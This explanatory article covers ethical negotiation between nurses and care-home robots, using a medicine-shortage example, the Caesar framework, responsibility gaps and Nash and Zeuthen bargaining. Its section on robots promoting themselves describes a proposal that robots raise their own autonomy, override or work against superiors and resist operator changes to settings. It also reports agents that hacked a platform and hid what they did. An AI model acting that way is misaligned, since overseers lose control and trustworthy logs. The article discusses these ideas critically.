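# Ethical negotiation between humans and robots: how they reach agreement and what happens when they do not

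## People and robots who must settle on one action

In ethical negotiation, people and robots that work together try to agree on a single action when they differ about what is right. The subject draws on two branches of computer science. Machine ethics studies how to give a program standards of right and wrong, and automated negotiation studies how programs can reach agreements on people's behalf. Autili, Memon and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Runtime Dimension of Ethics in Self-Adaptive Systems* that most work on automated negotiation concerns prices and resources, and very little concerns ethics.

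Much of the research is set in care homes. *Ethics of Autonomous Collective Decision-Making* (Frasheri, Struhar and colleagues, 2022) describes a home where robots deliver prescribed medicine, help with physiotherapy, washing and dressing, and keep residents company. Only a doctor may write or approve a prescription. A routine normally determines who does what, but people and robots need to negotiate when it breaks down, for example because a robot needs repair, a nurse calls in sick, or a drug runs short.

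### Agents, groups and agreement

An agent is a person, robot or program that takes part in a decision and can accept or refuse a proposal. A washing machine is not an agent, because it runs the same steps in the same order every time. *Dealing with ethical conflicts in autonomous agents and multi-agent systems* (Belloni, Berger and colleagues, 2015) distinguishes human operators, who work with a machine professionally, from human users, who rely on it without knowing how it works inside.

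A multi-agent system is a group of agents that interact, whether or not they share goals. Sometimes one central node decides for all of them. When the agents decide together, the group may be hierarchical, so that lower-ranked agents must comply with higher-ranked ones, or distributed, so that every agent's views carry equal weight. Frasheri and colleagues treat the care home as hierarchical. Their example of a distributed group is a set of self-driving cars at an intersection, where the cars have different owners and one may falsely claim to be an ambulance. People and robots in the care home may still need to negotiate, because the senior person may be absent or a robot may be designed to refuse orders that break its ethical rules, as in Frasheri and colleagues' Caesar framework.

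Negotiation is an exchange of offers, reasons or information meant to produce one action that all parties accept. Consensus exists when every party accepts the same action, though they may do so for different reasons. For example, a nurse may accept a lottery because it seems fair, and a robot because its program requires a random choice between equal claims. Convergence occurs when a negotiation moves to consensus, and deadlock occurs when it stalls or ends without consensus. The no-agreement outcome is whatever happens after a deadlock if no other rule decides. A home can prevent this outcome by adopting a fallback rule, which is fixed in advance and decides when negotiation fails.

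### Disagreement about facts, interests and ethics

Suppose a nurse tells a robot to bring a resident a pill at noon, but the robot's record lists the time as six in the evening. Both are trying to give the drug at the time the doctor prescribed. They disagree about a fact, and they can settle it by checking the prescription.

A conflict of interest, by contrast, arises when two residents want the same robot at ten o'clock, one for a walk and the other for help with washing. They agree on all the facts and neither thinks the other's request improper, but each wants to go first. A trade will usually settle it, with one resident going first today and the other tomorrow.

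An ethical disagreement is a conflict about what ought to be done that remains even when the parties agree on the facts. The standard care-home case is the "Medication Dilemma", which *Virtue Ethics For Ethically Tunable Robotic Assistants* (2024) simulates. A robot reminds a resident to take a medicine, detects that the resident has not taken it, and can immediately tell an off-site care worker, who could then step in. Reporting protects the resident's health but overrides the resident's choice. A relative may think health comes first while the resident thinks the choice is nobody else's business, and more accurate data from the robot's sensors would not settle their disagreement. Belloni and colleagues describe a diabetic patient who wants to eat sweets for once and confides this to a monitoring program whose job is to inform the physician. Ordinary errands can raise the same conflict.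 *ICRA Roboethics Challenge 2023* (2023) considers a care-home robot that people may ask to fetch medication, a wallet, medical records or, for one resident, cigarettes.

Actual quarrels often mix all of these, but separating them helps because they call for different remedies. Belloni and colleagues list several ways to handle an ethical conflict: delay the decision, delegate it to another agent, give up some goals, or search for new data. New data will help only if the parties were partly arguing about facts. Delay is harmless in the case of the sweets, but it can harm a patient who needs a drug tonight.

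### The medicine example

The following case is hypothetical, uses simple numbers, and comes up again in later sections. It adapts an episode that Frasheri and colleagues sketch, in which a care home runs short of medicine while the doctor is unavailable. The staff and robots must decide how to distribute what is left, and if they fail to agree, no patient gets any.

Six patients need a drug tonight, and the home has four doses. Each patient needs a whole dose. The doctor is away at first, so a nurse and a nurse-robot (a robot permitted to deliver medicine) must decide together who gets one. They agree on which patients are sickest and on what a missed dose would do to each. They have three options. URGENCY gives the doses to the four sickest patients. LOTTERY picks four of the six at random. MIXED treats the two sickest and picks two of the other four at random. If the nurse and the robot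 make no decision, the doses stay in the cupboard and nobody is treated.

Each patient's chance of a dose follows from simple counting:

| Patients | URGENCY | LOTTERY | MIXED | No decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two sickest | 1 | 2/3 | 1 | 0 |
| Third and fourth sickest | 1 | 2/3 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Two least sick | 0 | 2/3 | 1/2 | 0 |

All three options use all four doses, so they differ only in who bears the risk. LOTTERY treats both of the sickest two patients in only 6 of the 15 possible draws, or 40% of the time. The third and fourth sickest patients do worse under MIXED than under either of the other options, even though MIXED seems a natural compromise between a nurse who wants URGENCY and a robot that insists on LOTTERY. A compromise that is fair to the negotiators therefore need not be fair to the patients.

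Ethicists have argued for the principles behind both URGENCY and LOTTERY. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues, 2025) lists priority for the worst off, equal treatment, and maximum benefit among the usual principles for rationing medicine. URGENCY follows the first and LOTTERY the second. Maximum benefit would require knowing how much good a dose does each patient. The nurse and the robot already agree about that, but they disagree about how much the benefit should count. Frasheri and colleagues leave open who should have priority, as a problem the field has not solved.

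### What it means for a robot to have an ethical view

A robot can insist on LOTTERY without believing anything about fairness. It needs only a normative system (the set of rules by which an agent judges actions permitted, required or forbidden) and a program that checks proposals against those rules. A robot "has" an ethical view in the sense that it accepts and refuses proposals according to these rules. The rules may come from the robot's maker, a user or a language model, and their source determines whom the robot represents when it refuses.

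The oldest arrangement is for the maker to build in rules. In the care home of Frasheri and colleagues, the vendor supplies default settings and the home's administrator adjusts them, and a rule such as "do not cause harm" leads the robot to reject an excessive dose. Millar (2014) argues in *Technology as moral proxy* that a device which answers a moral question in use acts as a moral proxy for a person. On that view, a nurse-robot with a built-in preference for lotteries acts for its maker, and for the home to the extent that the home chose the setting, but the patients had no part in the choice. Autili and colleagues object that design-time rules assume people's ethical expectations are stable, uniform and foreseeable. They would fix only what the philosopher Luciano Floridi calls hard ethics, meaning law and binding rules, and leave open soft ethics, meaning the personal ethical preferences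 that remain legitimate within those limits.

A robot's ethical preferences can come from its user. *RobEthiChor* (Memon, Filippone and colleagues, 2025) describes robots that act on their users' ethical preferences and negotiate with each other when these differ. The preferences can take the form of an ethical profile, a machine-readable ranking for a given context. In an example from *A Self-Negotiation Framework for Ethical Decision-Making during Task Interruptions in Service Robots* (Reichert, Memon and colleagues, 2026), a user named Alice gives the top rank of 5 to helping people with health conditions first and a 2 to helping elderly people first, while Bob gives these a 3 and a 4. A robot with Alice's profile represents Alice, but in the medicine example it is hard to say who the user is. If the nurse-robot carried the nurse's profile, the nurse would in effect be negotiating with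 their own preferences. If it carried the profiles of the six patients, it would represent the people with most at stake, all of whom need one of the four doses.

It is harder to say whom a robot speaks for when a language model directs it. A language-model agent uses a large language model, a program that has learned to generate text from an enormous body of writing, to produce its messages and choices. Such models can also direct robots. In *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety*, Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues (2025) steer them with a "constitution", a list of rules in ordinary language at the start of the model's instructions. With the best constitution, the model's judgments matched people's 84.3% of the time on their safety tests. They do not recommend one constitution for everybody, because rules need to be adapted to different legal, cultural and administrative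 settings. A robot with a constitution speaks partly for whoever wrote it, but its training also shapes what it says. Dickerson and colleagues warn of a "stakeholder mismatch", in which a model's output reflects accidents of training or its developers' assumptions rather than the values of the people it affects.

*The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce, 2026) asked 12 models, in 19 configurations, how to allocate a kidney between two patients, and compared their answers with those of people in an earlier study. One patient had no history of unhealthy behaviour; the other had drunk heavily, smoked or used drugs. Among the people, 67.6% gave the kidney to the first patient. Models that reason at length before answering did so 9.4% of the time and other models 24.7%; the models usually chose to decide at random. The models held the second patient about as responsible for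 the behaviour as people did, with an average rating of 4.43 on a five-point scale against 4.42 for people. But they thought it more unfair to act on that judgment, rating the unfairness at 5.6 on a seven-point scale against 3.9 for people.

In their earlier kidney study, Dickerson and colleagues had found nearly the reverse: models rarely chose to flip a coin even when they had the option. Hosseini and colleagues attribute the difference to the cases. Their two patients differed only in past behaviour, which the models disregarded, while the earlier patients differed in age, number of dependants and drinking. Changing the wording of the random option made no difference. Individual models also depart from the pattern. Llama-4-Scout, for example, almost always chose the first patient and never randomised. A robot that agrees with a nurse about the patients may therefore disagree about the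 doses, and a software update might change its position. These results also do not predict a vote for LOTTERY in the medicine example, where the patients differ in how sick they are. The human figures are limited too, because they come mostly from educated people in Western countries.

### Whether consensus makes a decision right

If the nurse and the robot agree, their agreement may seem to settle the ethical question as well as the practical one. In *The Moral Authority of Consensus*, Walker and Lovat (2022) defend a version of this view for hospital medicine. By consensus they mean general agreement reached through argument, which excludes majority votes, traded favours and acquiescence under pressure. They do not require unanimity, which in their sense would mean that everyone also agrees in private. A participant may still prefer another course, as long as the chosen one is acceptable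 by that participant's own values.

Walker and Lovat start from the variety of values among patients, families and clinicians. Applying a rule without regard to context can do great harm. Truth-telling is a sound rule in general, but if a genetic test shows that a man in a highly traditional religious family is not his daughter's father, disclosure might in an extreme case lead to the mother's death. Walker and Lovat conclude that the people affected by a decision must together test their principles against the particular case through dialogue. They must be willing to understand one another, use terms in the same way, and be free to raise and question any relevant argument, with no open or hidden compulsion. Drawing on the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, Walker and Lovat hold that a decision reached this way has moral authority for that situation, though not for all others.

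The bioethicist J. Clint Parker objected in 2019 that agreement seems neither sufficient nor necessary for a decision to have moral force. The medicine example shows why it is not sufficient, since the nurse and the robot could agree to treat the four most popular patients, and they would be wrong. Walker and Lovat answer cases like this by writing that the past majorities that condoned slavery and denied women the vote were votes of men, never a consensus in their sense. This answer works, but once the definition excludes agreements that leave out or coerce the people affected, much of the moral authority comes from inclusion and freedom, which are good whether or not anyone ends up agreeing.

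Their claim is also ambiguous. They quote with approval the idea that deliberation is "what makes the answer right", which would mean that no right answer exists beforehand. Elsewhere they say that proper dialogue will probably find the morally correct decision, which implies that one already exists. The second claim is easier to defend, but it makes consensus evidence of the right answer, and evidence can mislead. On that reading, Parker's objection is compatible with most of what they say.

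An agreement between the nurse and the robot would carry little authority. The six patients take no part in the discussion. The nurse may outrank the robot, which is a form of compulsion, and a robot with fixed rules cannot change its position in response to a good argument. If the two settle on MIXED merely because each prefers it to the other's proposal, they have made the kind of bargain that Walker and Lovat refuse to call consensus. MIXED might still be the best available decision, but its merit would depend on how it treats the patients.

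Whether agreement is necessary matters more when time is short. Walker and Lovat discuss parents who refuse chemotherapy for their child on religious grounds and will not enter into argument. They suggest that such parents have excluded themselves from the dialogue, and that the state may decide in their place for the child's good. This comes close to granting Parker's point, since it allows a decision to be justified over the objection of people it deeply affects. When a proper dialogue fails, Walker and Lovat say, some participants' values have overridden those of others, and nobody can be sure that the decision has moral authority. They add that in clinical work "making no decision is making a decision". In the medicine example, making no decision means that none of the six patients gets the drug, which both the nurse and the robot consider worse than any of the three options.

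## How a robot decides whether to accept a request: the Caesar framework

Before a robot can negotiate with a nurse over four doses, it needs a way to decide whether to accept or refuse each of the nurse's requests, such as "treat the four sickest" or "bring the pill at noon". Frasheri and colleagues designed the Caesar framework for this step. They named it after Julius Caesar because his killing by several senators raises the questions of whether a group decision was right and who in the group should answer for it.

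Caesar is a plan for building software that sets out what an agent must consider before it acts on a request and how the results of each check feed into the others. Programmers have to supply the rest, including the ethical rules and the formula for trust. Frasheri and colleagues applied the plan to an imagined care home and a small traffic simulation but did not install it on a real robot.

### The three layers

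The first layer handles the agent's own decisions. It contains the normative system, the agent's level of autonomy and its strategies for acting and negotiating. It also records the agent's rank and role, which Frasheri and colleagues distinguish. Rank is a title in the organisation, such as doctor or nurse, while role is the agent's position in an interaction (leader, peer, subordinate, or proxy for a human). A nurse-robot that moves from subordinate to peer changes its role but keeps its rank. A Caesar agent cannot adopt a plan that conflicts with its normative system, so even a very obedient one can refuse requests that would break its rules.

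The second layer holds settings for security, safety and privacy. In the care home, the security settings determine who may read or alter patient records, and the safety settings limit how fast a robot may move near residents. Designers can add other concerns, such as fairness, but they must decide for themselves which takes priority when two conflict. Once the robot is in use, its human operator can change these settings only by sending a request, which the robot may refuse as unethical.

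The third layer holds the agent's trust in others. Trust here means an estimate of how likely another person or machine is to do a particular thing, made before the agent can observe whether it happens. A care robot bases this estimate first on the other party's place in the hierarchy and then on their past dealings.

### One request through the three checks

If a nurse-robot receives the message "increase the dose for patient x", it runs three checks, one for each of the layers that Frasheri and colleagues call L1, L2 and L3.

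L1 compares the content of the request with the normative system. A request for a dose above the permitted limit fails this check, and the robot can refuse at once. If the dose is within the limit, L1 cannot determine whether the robot should accept the request, because the same increase could be good treatment if a doctor asks for it but dangerous if a visitor does.

L2 compares the request with the settings for security, safety and privacy. For a change of dose, the main issue is whether the sender has clearance to order one. L3 then computes how far the robot should trust the sender, using the sender's rank, their history and the results of the earlier checks. The results all go back to "local behaviour", a component of the first layer, which decides whether to accept the request, refuse it or exclude the sender from the discussion.

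The table applies these checks to four versions of the request. It uses invented figures, with a doctor's prescription of 10 milligrams and a permitted maximum of 20.

| Request | L1: content | L2: settings | L3: trust in sender | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor asks for 50 mg | Fails | Not needed | Not needed | Refusal |
| Doctor asks for 15 mg | Passes | Passes | High | Acceptance |
| Visitor asks for 15 mg | Passes | Fails | Low | Refusal |
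| Nurse asks for 15 mg while no doctor is available | Passes | Fails | Fairly high | Depends on the design |

The nurse's request is the difficult one. Frasheri and colleagues discuss a similar emergency, in which a robot is asked to let a nurse or an intern perform a procedure normally reserved for a senior doctor. L2 detects that this breaches the safety settings. But if doing nothing would certainly kill the patient, local behaviour may weigh a temporary breach against the better chance of survival. The robot can therefore override L2's settings in an emergency, but not the normative system.

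The designer must decide how the robot does this weighing. Frasheri and colleagues give no threshold for trust and do not say whether high trust can make up for missing clearance. Their example is also unclear about who may change a dose. One passage says that only a doctor may write or approve a prescription, but another lists adjusting the dose to the patient's condition among the nurse-robot's permitted tasks, so two homes could both follow the framework and give the nurse opposite answers.

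L1 is also limited by the robot's information and rules. The robot can recognise an overdose only if it knows the limit for that drug. A flat prohibition can be wrong in some situations. Frasheri and colleagues give "hit that person with a chair" as an example of an order that a robot should discard immediately, but add that it might be acceptable if the person were an intruder attacking someone.

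### What happens after a refusal

What a robot does after refusing a request depends on how the designer has set its autonomy. If its autonomy is fixed, it halts until an eligible supervisor resolves the issue. If its autonomy is adjustable, it may raise its own role and try to resolve the issue itself. For example, a subordinate robot could begin to act as a peer, deny the sender access or call security.

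When a robot using Caesar refuses a request, the person who made it has no right to insist. Slavkovik, Farrell and colleagues argue in *Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines* (2026) that people should have that right in many cases. In their scheme, a machine that refuses must give reasons that a person can dispute. The person may then override some refusals by showing that they have the authority to do so and accepting liability for the result.

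Whether a user can override a refusal depends on the reason for it. Nobody can override a refusal when the task is impossible. A user may override a refusal that protects only the user, and may override an ethical or legal refusal after a dialogue. A user may not override a refusal that protects the surroundings, including other people, because those people have not consented to the risk. Slavkovik and colleagues are less consistent about danger to the user. They would let a user override a refusal meant to keep the user safe, but they also say that the blind owner of a robot guide dog should not be able to order it into the path of a speeding car.

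Under this scheme, the nurse could not force the robot to deliver an overdose, because the patient would bear the harm. If the robot refused URGENCY because its rules require a lottery, it would be refusing on ethical grounds, and the nurse could override it. But the line between safety and ethical refusals is unclear here, because the two least sick patients get nothing under URGENCY and, like a bystander, have not consented to that risk. If the robot classed its objection as a matter of safety, the nurse could not override it.

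### The medicine shortage

The medicine example is inspired by a hypothetical care-home case that Frasheri and colleagues describe in a few paragraphs. In their version, patients can influence the decision, for instance by declining a dose so somebody else can have it. As in the medicine example, no patient gets a dose if the negotiation does not converge.

Frasheri and colleagues state this last outcome but do not simulate it or calculate how likely it is. They leave the priority rules open and make no assumption about how agents with conflicting opinions reach consensus.

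These gaps matter because the three checks assess one request at a time. Suppose the nurse proposes URGENCY and the robot has no rule about lotteries. URGENCY passes L1, but so would LOTTERY and MIXED, and the checks do not rank these proposals. If the robot's rules instead require a random choice between the patients, URGENCY fails L1 and the robot refuses. Caesar has no method for choosing a counter-proposal or for deciding whether MIXED is close enough to a lottery to be acceptable. Caesar can therefore keep a harmful or unauthorised proposal out of a negotiation, but it cannot end the negotiation.

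In this case, patients who go without a dose may need more monitoring and care, so the choice of who gets the medicine also changes the work of the staff and robots for the rest of the day. The negotiation needs to cover that work as well as the doses.

### A lie at the intersection

Frasheri and colleagues did program their other example, a road intersection, on the simulation platform Gama. Five cars each travelled from a random starting point to a random destination. The traffic light normally switched between red and green at a fixed interval. Each car broadcast whether it had priority, as an ambulance does, when it approached the intersection. If a car broadcast that it had priority, the light turned green for it and returned to normal after it had passed.

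They ran 800 simulations in each of four conditions: no priority car and no liar, one priority car and no liar, no priority car and one liar, and one of each. To measure the effect of a lie, they expressed each car's average travel time with a liar present as a percentage of its average time without one. A figure above 100% meant the lie had delayed that car.

With no real priority car on the road, the car that falsely claimed priority reached its destination sooner on average, and all the other cars arrived later. When there was a real priority car, the false claim delayed that car too, as it would delay an ambulance in a city.

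The result follows almost directly from the set-up, since the light treated a false claim exactly like a true one. The cars did not compute trust, and the simulation had no security settings that could have exposed the liar. The simulation illustrates why a group of agents needs checks like Caesar's, but it did not test whether those checks would work. A test would compare cars that remember earlier lies with cars that do not.

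Frasheri and colleagues describe how such a memory could expose false claims. If every car records the status that others broadcast, the cars will eventually detect one that identifies itself as an ambulance on Monday and an ordinary car on Tuesday. This requires the same parties to meet repeatedly, which is more common among care home staff than among strangers at an intersection, and it doesn't protect against somebody who lies only once.

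The same kind of lie could affect the medicine example. Under URGENCY, a relative or robot that exaggerates one patient's condition can move that patient into the top four and push another out. Under LOTTERY, exaggerating gains nothing because all six patients have the same chance however sick they seem. This practical argument for LOTTERY does not depend on any view about fairness, but it matters only when the parties cannot verify how sick the patients are. In the medicine example, they already agree on how sick each patient is.

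### Tracing who decided what

A Caesar agent can record the output of each of its layers. If a joint decision turns out badly, an investigator can use these records to trace it back to the decisions of individual agents, and to the separate checks behind each one.

Suppose patient x falls ill after the robot raises the dose to 15 milligrams. The L1 record shows which limit the robot applied. The L2 record might show that the sender had clearance only because somebody had loosened the security settings the day before. The L3 record shows how much the robot trusted the sender, and why. The investigator can then ask who changed the settings. The log cannot show how that person persuaded the robot to accept the change, which Frasheri and colleagues acknowledge would need further investigation.

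A log is of limited use if people can deny what it contains. Frasheri and colleagues therefore adopt Yumerefendi and Chase's 2005 proposal that every request carry a digital signature, a code that only the sender's secret key can produce. A nurse who signs "increase the dose" cannot later deny having sent it. This requires extra storage and computing, and everyone involved loses some privacy. Yumerefendi and Chase thought complete accountability was impractical for such systems and suggested aiming for a known probability of catching misconduct.

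Even a perfect record does not settle who should bear the blame. It might be the person who sent the request, the administrator who chose the settings, the programmer or the maker of a faulty sensor. Some researchers would also hold the robot accountable, because a robot that learns on the job may behave in ways its developers could not have predicted. Others object that developers would use the robot as a scapegoat. Fixed autonomy makes the investigator's work easier, since everyone knows in advance which decisions the robot may make. If a robot can change its role during a dispute, nobody can know beforehand who will be in charge when harm occurs.

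### Who answers when nothing was decided

Logs are most useful for explaining actions, but in the medicine example the harm may come from inaction. If the nurse and the robot never agree, the log will show two refusals, each consistent with the rules of the agent that made it.

Naumov and Tao (2025), in *Responsibility Gap in Collective Decision Making*, explain why it can be hard to hold anyone responsible for this. They study procedures that end in Yes or No. They define an agent as responsible for an outcome if, at some point during the procedure, that agent could have guaranteed the opposite outcome whatever the others did. A responsibility gap exists when no single agent is responsible for the outcome.

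One example is the procedure for launching American Minuteman II missiles. The President must authorise the launch, and then two officers must turn their keys at the same moment. The keys are 12 feet apart, so one officer cannot turn both. If the missiles are launched, all three people are responsible, since each could have prevented it. If the country is under attack and the missiles are not launched, nobody is responsible, since none of the three could have guaranteed a launch alone.

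The cupboard works in the same way if it opens only when the nurse and the robot consent to the same option at the same moment. Both are responsible for any doses they hand out, because each could have blocked the treatment, but neither is responsible for the patients who get nothing, because neither could have secured the treatment alone. *Peer Oversight in Collective Decision Making* (2026) reaches a similar result for three factories whose pollution kills fish. When the factories choose at the same time where to dump it, none is individually responsible for the harm.

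The order of moves can close the gap. Suppose the robot has committed to LOTTERY and the nurse only needs to accept. The nurse can then guarantee that four patients get treated, so a nurse who refuses is responsible, under Naumov and Tao's definition, for nobody being treated. The same applies to a robot that rejects a standing offer of URGENCY, if it was able to accept. If its normative system ruled out URGENCY, it could not have accepted, and an investigator should turn to whoever wrote or approved the rule. A useful log would therefore record which offers were open when the talks ended and which of them each agent could have accepted.

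Under this definition, whoever could have changed the outcome is responsible for it and so owes the patients an explanation. They are not necessarily to blame, since the nurse, for example, may have had good reasons to reject a lottery.

*Diffusion of Responsibility in Collective Decision Making* (Naumov and Tao, 2025) examines the related problem of several agents sharing responsibility so that no individual clearly answers for the outcome. With two agents, the only way to avoid this gap in responsibility is to let one of them decide alone. Naumov and Tao also prove that, when all the agents can see what has happened so far, removing every gap requires that the decision always reach a point at which one agent can force either answer. They call such a procedure an "elected dictatorship" because the earlier steps may determine who that agent is. For example, a dean who may either decide a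 question or pass it to a committee is responsible for the result in both cases.

This result is awkward for the care home. A doctor with the power to decide would close the gap, but the decision would no longer be a joint one. Caesar's rule that a robot with fixed autonomy waits for a supervisor has the same effect if a supervisor with that power arrives, but the gap remains if nobody comes.

### Whether a robot may promote itself

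Frasheri and colleagues write that a robot with adjustable autonomy can raise its autonomy, change its role and refuse a command if it judges its superior to be unethical. A more autonomous robot could actively work against the superior, for example by steering the negotiation towards an ethical conclusion. It could also change from a human's proxy into a peer, detaching itself from the person it was representing.

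The motive for this is reasonable, since superiors sometimes give terrible orders and a robot that halts may leave a patient in danger. But the proposal relies heavily on the robot's ability to tell an unethical superior from one who merely disagrees with it. Many ethicists share the view of a nurse who wants URGENCY, yet if the robot's rules permit only a random choice, the nurse's proposal fails L1 just as an overdose does. Two robots with different rules could each judge the other unethical and try to take charge. The robot may also have false information, and Frasheri and colleagues accept that a malicious agent could mislead even a robot whose autonomy is fixed.

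Microsoft has taken nearly the opposite position for its AI models. In September 2026 it published a draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct, which Help Net Security's *Microsoft sets security and safety rules for its AI models* (2026) summarises. Models must respect attempts to interrupt, correct or shut them down. They may not set their own goals, escalate their access, or hide traces of their actions from human auditors. If finishing a task would break the code, the model should fail the task, according to Digital Trends' *Microsoft’s new AI rulebook puts human control above everything else*. Microsoft has not yet trained any model on the draft and plans to use a revised version from 2027.

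Under the draft, a model must refuse some requests, such as a user's request for help with a chemical weapon, because the code ranks above the policies of the organisation that runs the model, and those policies rank above the user's instructions. A Caesar robot that only declines a request for an overdose would be broadly consistent with this. The two approaches differ when the robot does more than decline. A robot that promotes itself to peer to overrule a nurse is escalating its own authority, and one that rejects an operator's change to its settings is resisting correction.

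Recent events give Microsoft's caution some support. Reuters' *Microsoft drafts AI code to keep all future systems under human control* reports that about 700 OpenAI agents hacked the software platform Hugging Face in July 2026 and sometimes tried to hide what they had done. Mustafa Suleyman, who heads Microsoft AI, called this "a warning shot". The incident shows that agents can exceed their authority and conceal it, and such concealment would undermine the logs that make a self-promoting robot accountable. It does not refute Frasheri and colleagues' idea, because those agents were not defending anybody against an unethical superior.

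Strict deference can also fail. Davidson (2026), in *Hard cases for AI behavioural design*, imagines a general who orders an AI-controlled force to seize the US Capitol. The general supports the order with a legal memorandum from the government office whose opinions bind the executive branch, but the AI finds the reasoning unsound. If it obeys, it may be assisting a coup, but refusing would place its own legal judgment above that of a legitimate human authority. Because the general depends on the AI's cooperation, the AI can keep the force out of a coup by refusing, without taking command of anything.

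In the medicine example, a robot that declines to carry out URGENCY and then waits has broken no rule of Microsoft's draft, but the doses are still in the cupboard. People are therefore most tempted to let robots promote themselves when inaction does the harm. A safer remedy is for the home to decide in advance what a robot may do when no doctor can be reached, such as sounding an alarm or calling another supervisor, so that the robot uses authority people have given it. Microsoft's draft also leaves part of this problem unsettled, because the company is still asking the public how the code should deal with multi-agent systems.

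A robot under such limits may refuse URGENCY but may not impose LOTTERY. It can still propose an option that the nurse might accept, though Caesar includes no method for finding one.

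## Offers, concessions and the outcome if talks fail

Bargaining theory offers several methods for finding an option that both sides can accept. It began in economics as the study of how a buyer and a seller, or an employer and a union, agree on terms, and computer scientists have turned parts of it into rules that programs can follow. The theory starts by giving each option a score for each party, which economists call a utility. The score measures only how strongly the party prefers one option to another.

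Suppose the nurse and the robot in the medicine example score the options as follows. The last row multiplies the two scores.

| | URGENCY | MIXED | LOTTERY | No agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nurse | 9 | 7 | 3 | 0 |
| Robot | 2 | 6 | 8 | 0 |
| Product | 18 | 42 | 24 | 0 |

The scores are hypothetical. The nurse's scores might reflect how well each plan protects the sickest patients, and the robot's might reflect how close each plan comes to an equal draw. Neither set measures what happens to the patients' health.

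### The Nash solution

The mathematician John Nash proposed the best-known rule for picking one option from such a table in *The Bargaining Problem* (1950). He imagined two highly rational people with equal bargaining skill, each of whom knows the other's preferences completely, and set conditions for a reasonable settlement. No other available option should be better for both. If the two people are in mirror-image positions, they should gain equally. If they would choose an option from a long list, they should still choose it after other options are removed. Changing the units of either person's scores should not change the settlement.

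Nash proved that only one rule meets all these conditions. It selects the option x that maximises

(u₁(x) − d₁) × (u₂(x) − d₂)

where u₁(x) and u₂(x) are the two parties' scores for x, and d₁ and d₂ are their scores for the no-agreement outcome. Each bracket is therefore a party's gain over having no agreement. In the medicine example d₁ and d₂ are both 0, so the rule picks MIXED, with a product of 42.

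A product favours options that give something to both sides, since it is zero if either side gains nothing. Unlike a sum, it also ranks the options the same way if one side's scores are all multiplied by ten. The sums here are 11, 13 and 11, so MIXED would also win by addition. But if the robot's programmer had used a scale ten times as long, the sums would be 29, 67 and 83, and LOTTERY would win although nobody's views had changed. The products would all be ten times larger, and MIXED would still come first.

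Nash also let the parties choose between options at random. A coin toss between URGENCY and LOTTERY would be worth 6 on average to the nurse and 5 to the robot, which is worse for both than MIXED. No random mixture of the three plans has a higher product than MIXED.

Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975), in *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, proved that a different list of four conditions also yields a unique solution. Their solution gives each party the same fraction of the largest gain it could have obtained. MIXED comes close, giving the nurse 7/9 of the nurse's best score and the robot 6/8 of its own. In other cases, this rule and Nash's can lead to different agreements, so a care home that adopts one of them is taking a position on what counts as fair.

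### How offers and concessions lead to agreement

Nash's rule identifies a settlement but not the steps towards it. In the simplest procedure, alternating offers, one party makes a proposal and the other either accepts it or makes a counter-proposal. The economist Ariel Rubinstein analysed this procedure in 1982 for two parties dividing a sum that loses value with every round of delay. Suppose a share that arrives one round later is worth δ₁ times as much to the first party and δ₂ times as much to the second. Rational parties who know all this agree at once, and the one that makes the first offer receives this fraction of the sum:

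(1 − δ₂) / (1 − δ₁δ₂)

If δ₁ and δ₂ are both 0.9, the first party gets about 53%. If δ₂ falls to 0.5, because delay hurts the second party more, the first party gets about 91%. Impatience has a similar effect on the choice between three fixed plans for four doses, although the plans can't be divided like a sum of money. A nurse watching patients get worse is under more pressure to settle than a robot whose program does not penalize delay.

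Programs that bargain need a protocol, a set of rules about which moves each party may make. *Monotonic Concession Protocols for Multilateral Negotiation* (Endriss, 2006) examines one that formalises ordinary haggling. Both parties make a proposal at the same time. In each later round, a party either repeats its last proposal or concedes by making a new one that the other party likes better. They agree as soon as one party likes the other's proposal at least as much as its own. If neither concedes in a round, the talks end and both get the no-agreement outcome.

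These rules do not determine who should concede. The Danish economist Frederik Zeuthen suggested in 1930 that it should be the party less willing to risk failure. He measured this willingness by a ratio:

(score of own proposal − score of the other's proposal) / (score of own proposal − score of no agreement)

The numerator is what a party loses by giving in, and the denominator is what it loses if the talks fail. The party with the lower ratio concedes, just far enough to make the other concede next. If the ratios are equal, both concede. In the medicine example the talks take three rounds:

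| Round | Nurse proposes | Robot proposes | Nurse's ratio | Robot's ratio | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | URGENCY | LOTTERY | (9 − 3)/9 = 0.67 | (8 − 2)/8 = 0.75 | Nurse concedes |
| 2 | MIXED | LOTTERY | (7 − 3)/7 = 0.57 | (8 − 6)/8 = 0.25 | Robot concedes |
| 3 | MIXED | MIXED | | | Agreement |

The economist John Harsanyi explained in 1956 why a rational party might behave this way, and *Bilateral Negotiation* (Endriss, 2006) reconstructs his argument. Suppose the nurse thinks there is a probability p that the robot will never accept URGENCY. Insisting on URGENCY is then worth 9 × (1 − p) on average, while accepting LOTTERY is worth 3 for certain. Insisting is the better choice only if p is below 2/3, which is the nurse's ratio in round 1. A party's ratio is therefore the greatest risk of failure that it makes sense to take.

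Harsanyi also proved that two parties who both follow Zeuthen's strategy end at the option with the highest product. Rearranging the formula shows that the party with the lower ratio always has the proposal with the lower product. In round 1, the nurse's URGENCY has a product of 18 and the robot's LOTTERY has 24, so the nurse concedes. In round 2, the nurse's MIXED has a product of 42 and LOTTERY still has 24, so the robot concedes.

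### When the parties are certain to agree

Talks between two parties must end if the number of options is finite, because each concession moves a proposal further up the other party's ranking. But they may end in deadlock. The parties are certain to agree if at least one option is better for both than no agreement, each knows the other's scores, and both follow Zeuthen's strategy. At least one of them then concedes in every round, which is always possible because a party can adopt the other's proposal.

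If the robot's program never moves from LOTTERY, however, the talks can fail even though both parties prefer MIXED to no agreement. Once the nurse has offered MIXED, the nurse has the higher ratio and waits for the robot to concede, which it never does. Parties who follow the strategy may also be tempted to abandon it at the last step. When their ratios are equal and they are one concession away from agreement, both should concede and let a coin toss decide between their proposals. Endriss points out that a party that expects the other to concede does better by refusing to concede, and if both refuse, they deadlock.

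A one-round protocol removes this temptation. Each party makes one proposal, and the proposal with the higher product wins. The nurse and the robot would both propose MIXED and finish immediately. Endriss asks why anyone would agree to such a protocol. The question is fair because the parties must accept the product as their standard before they begin.

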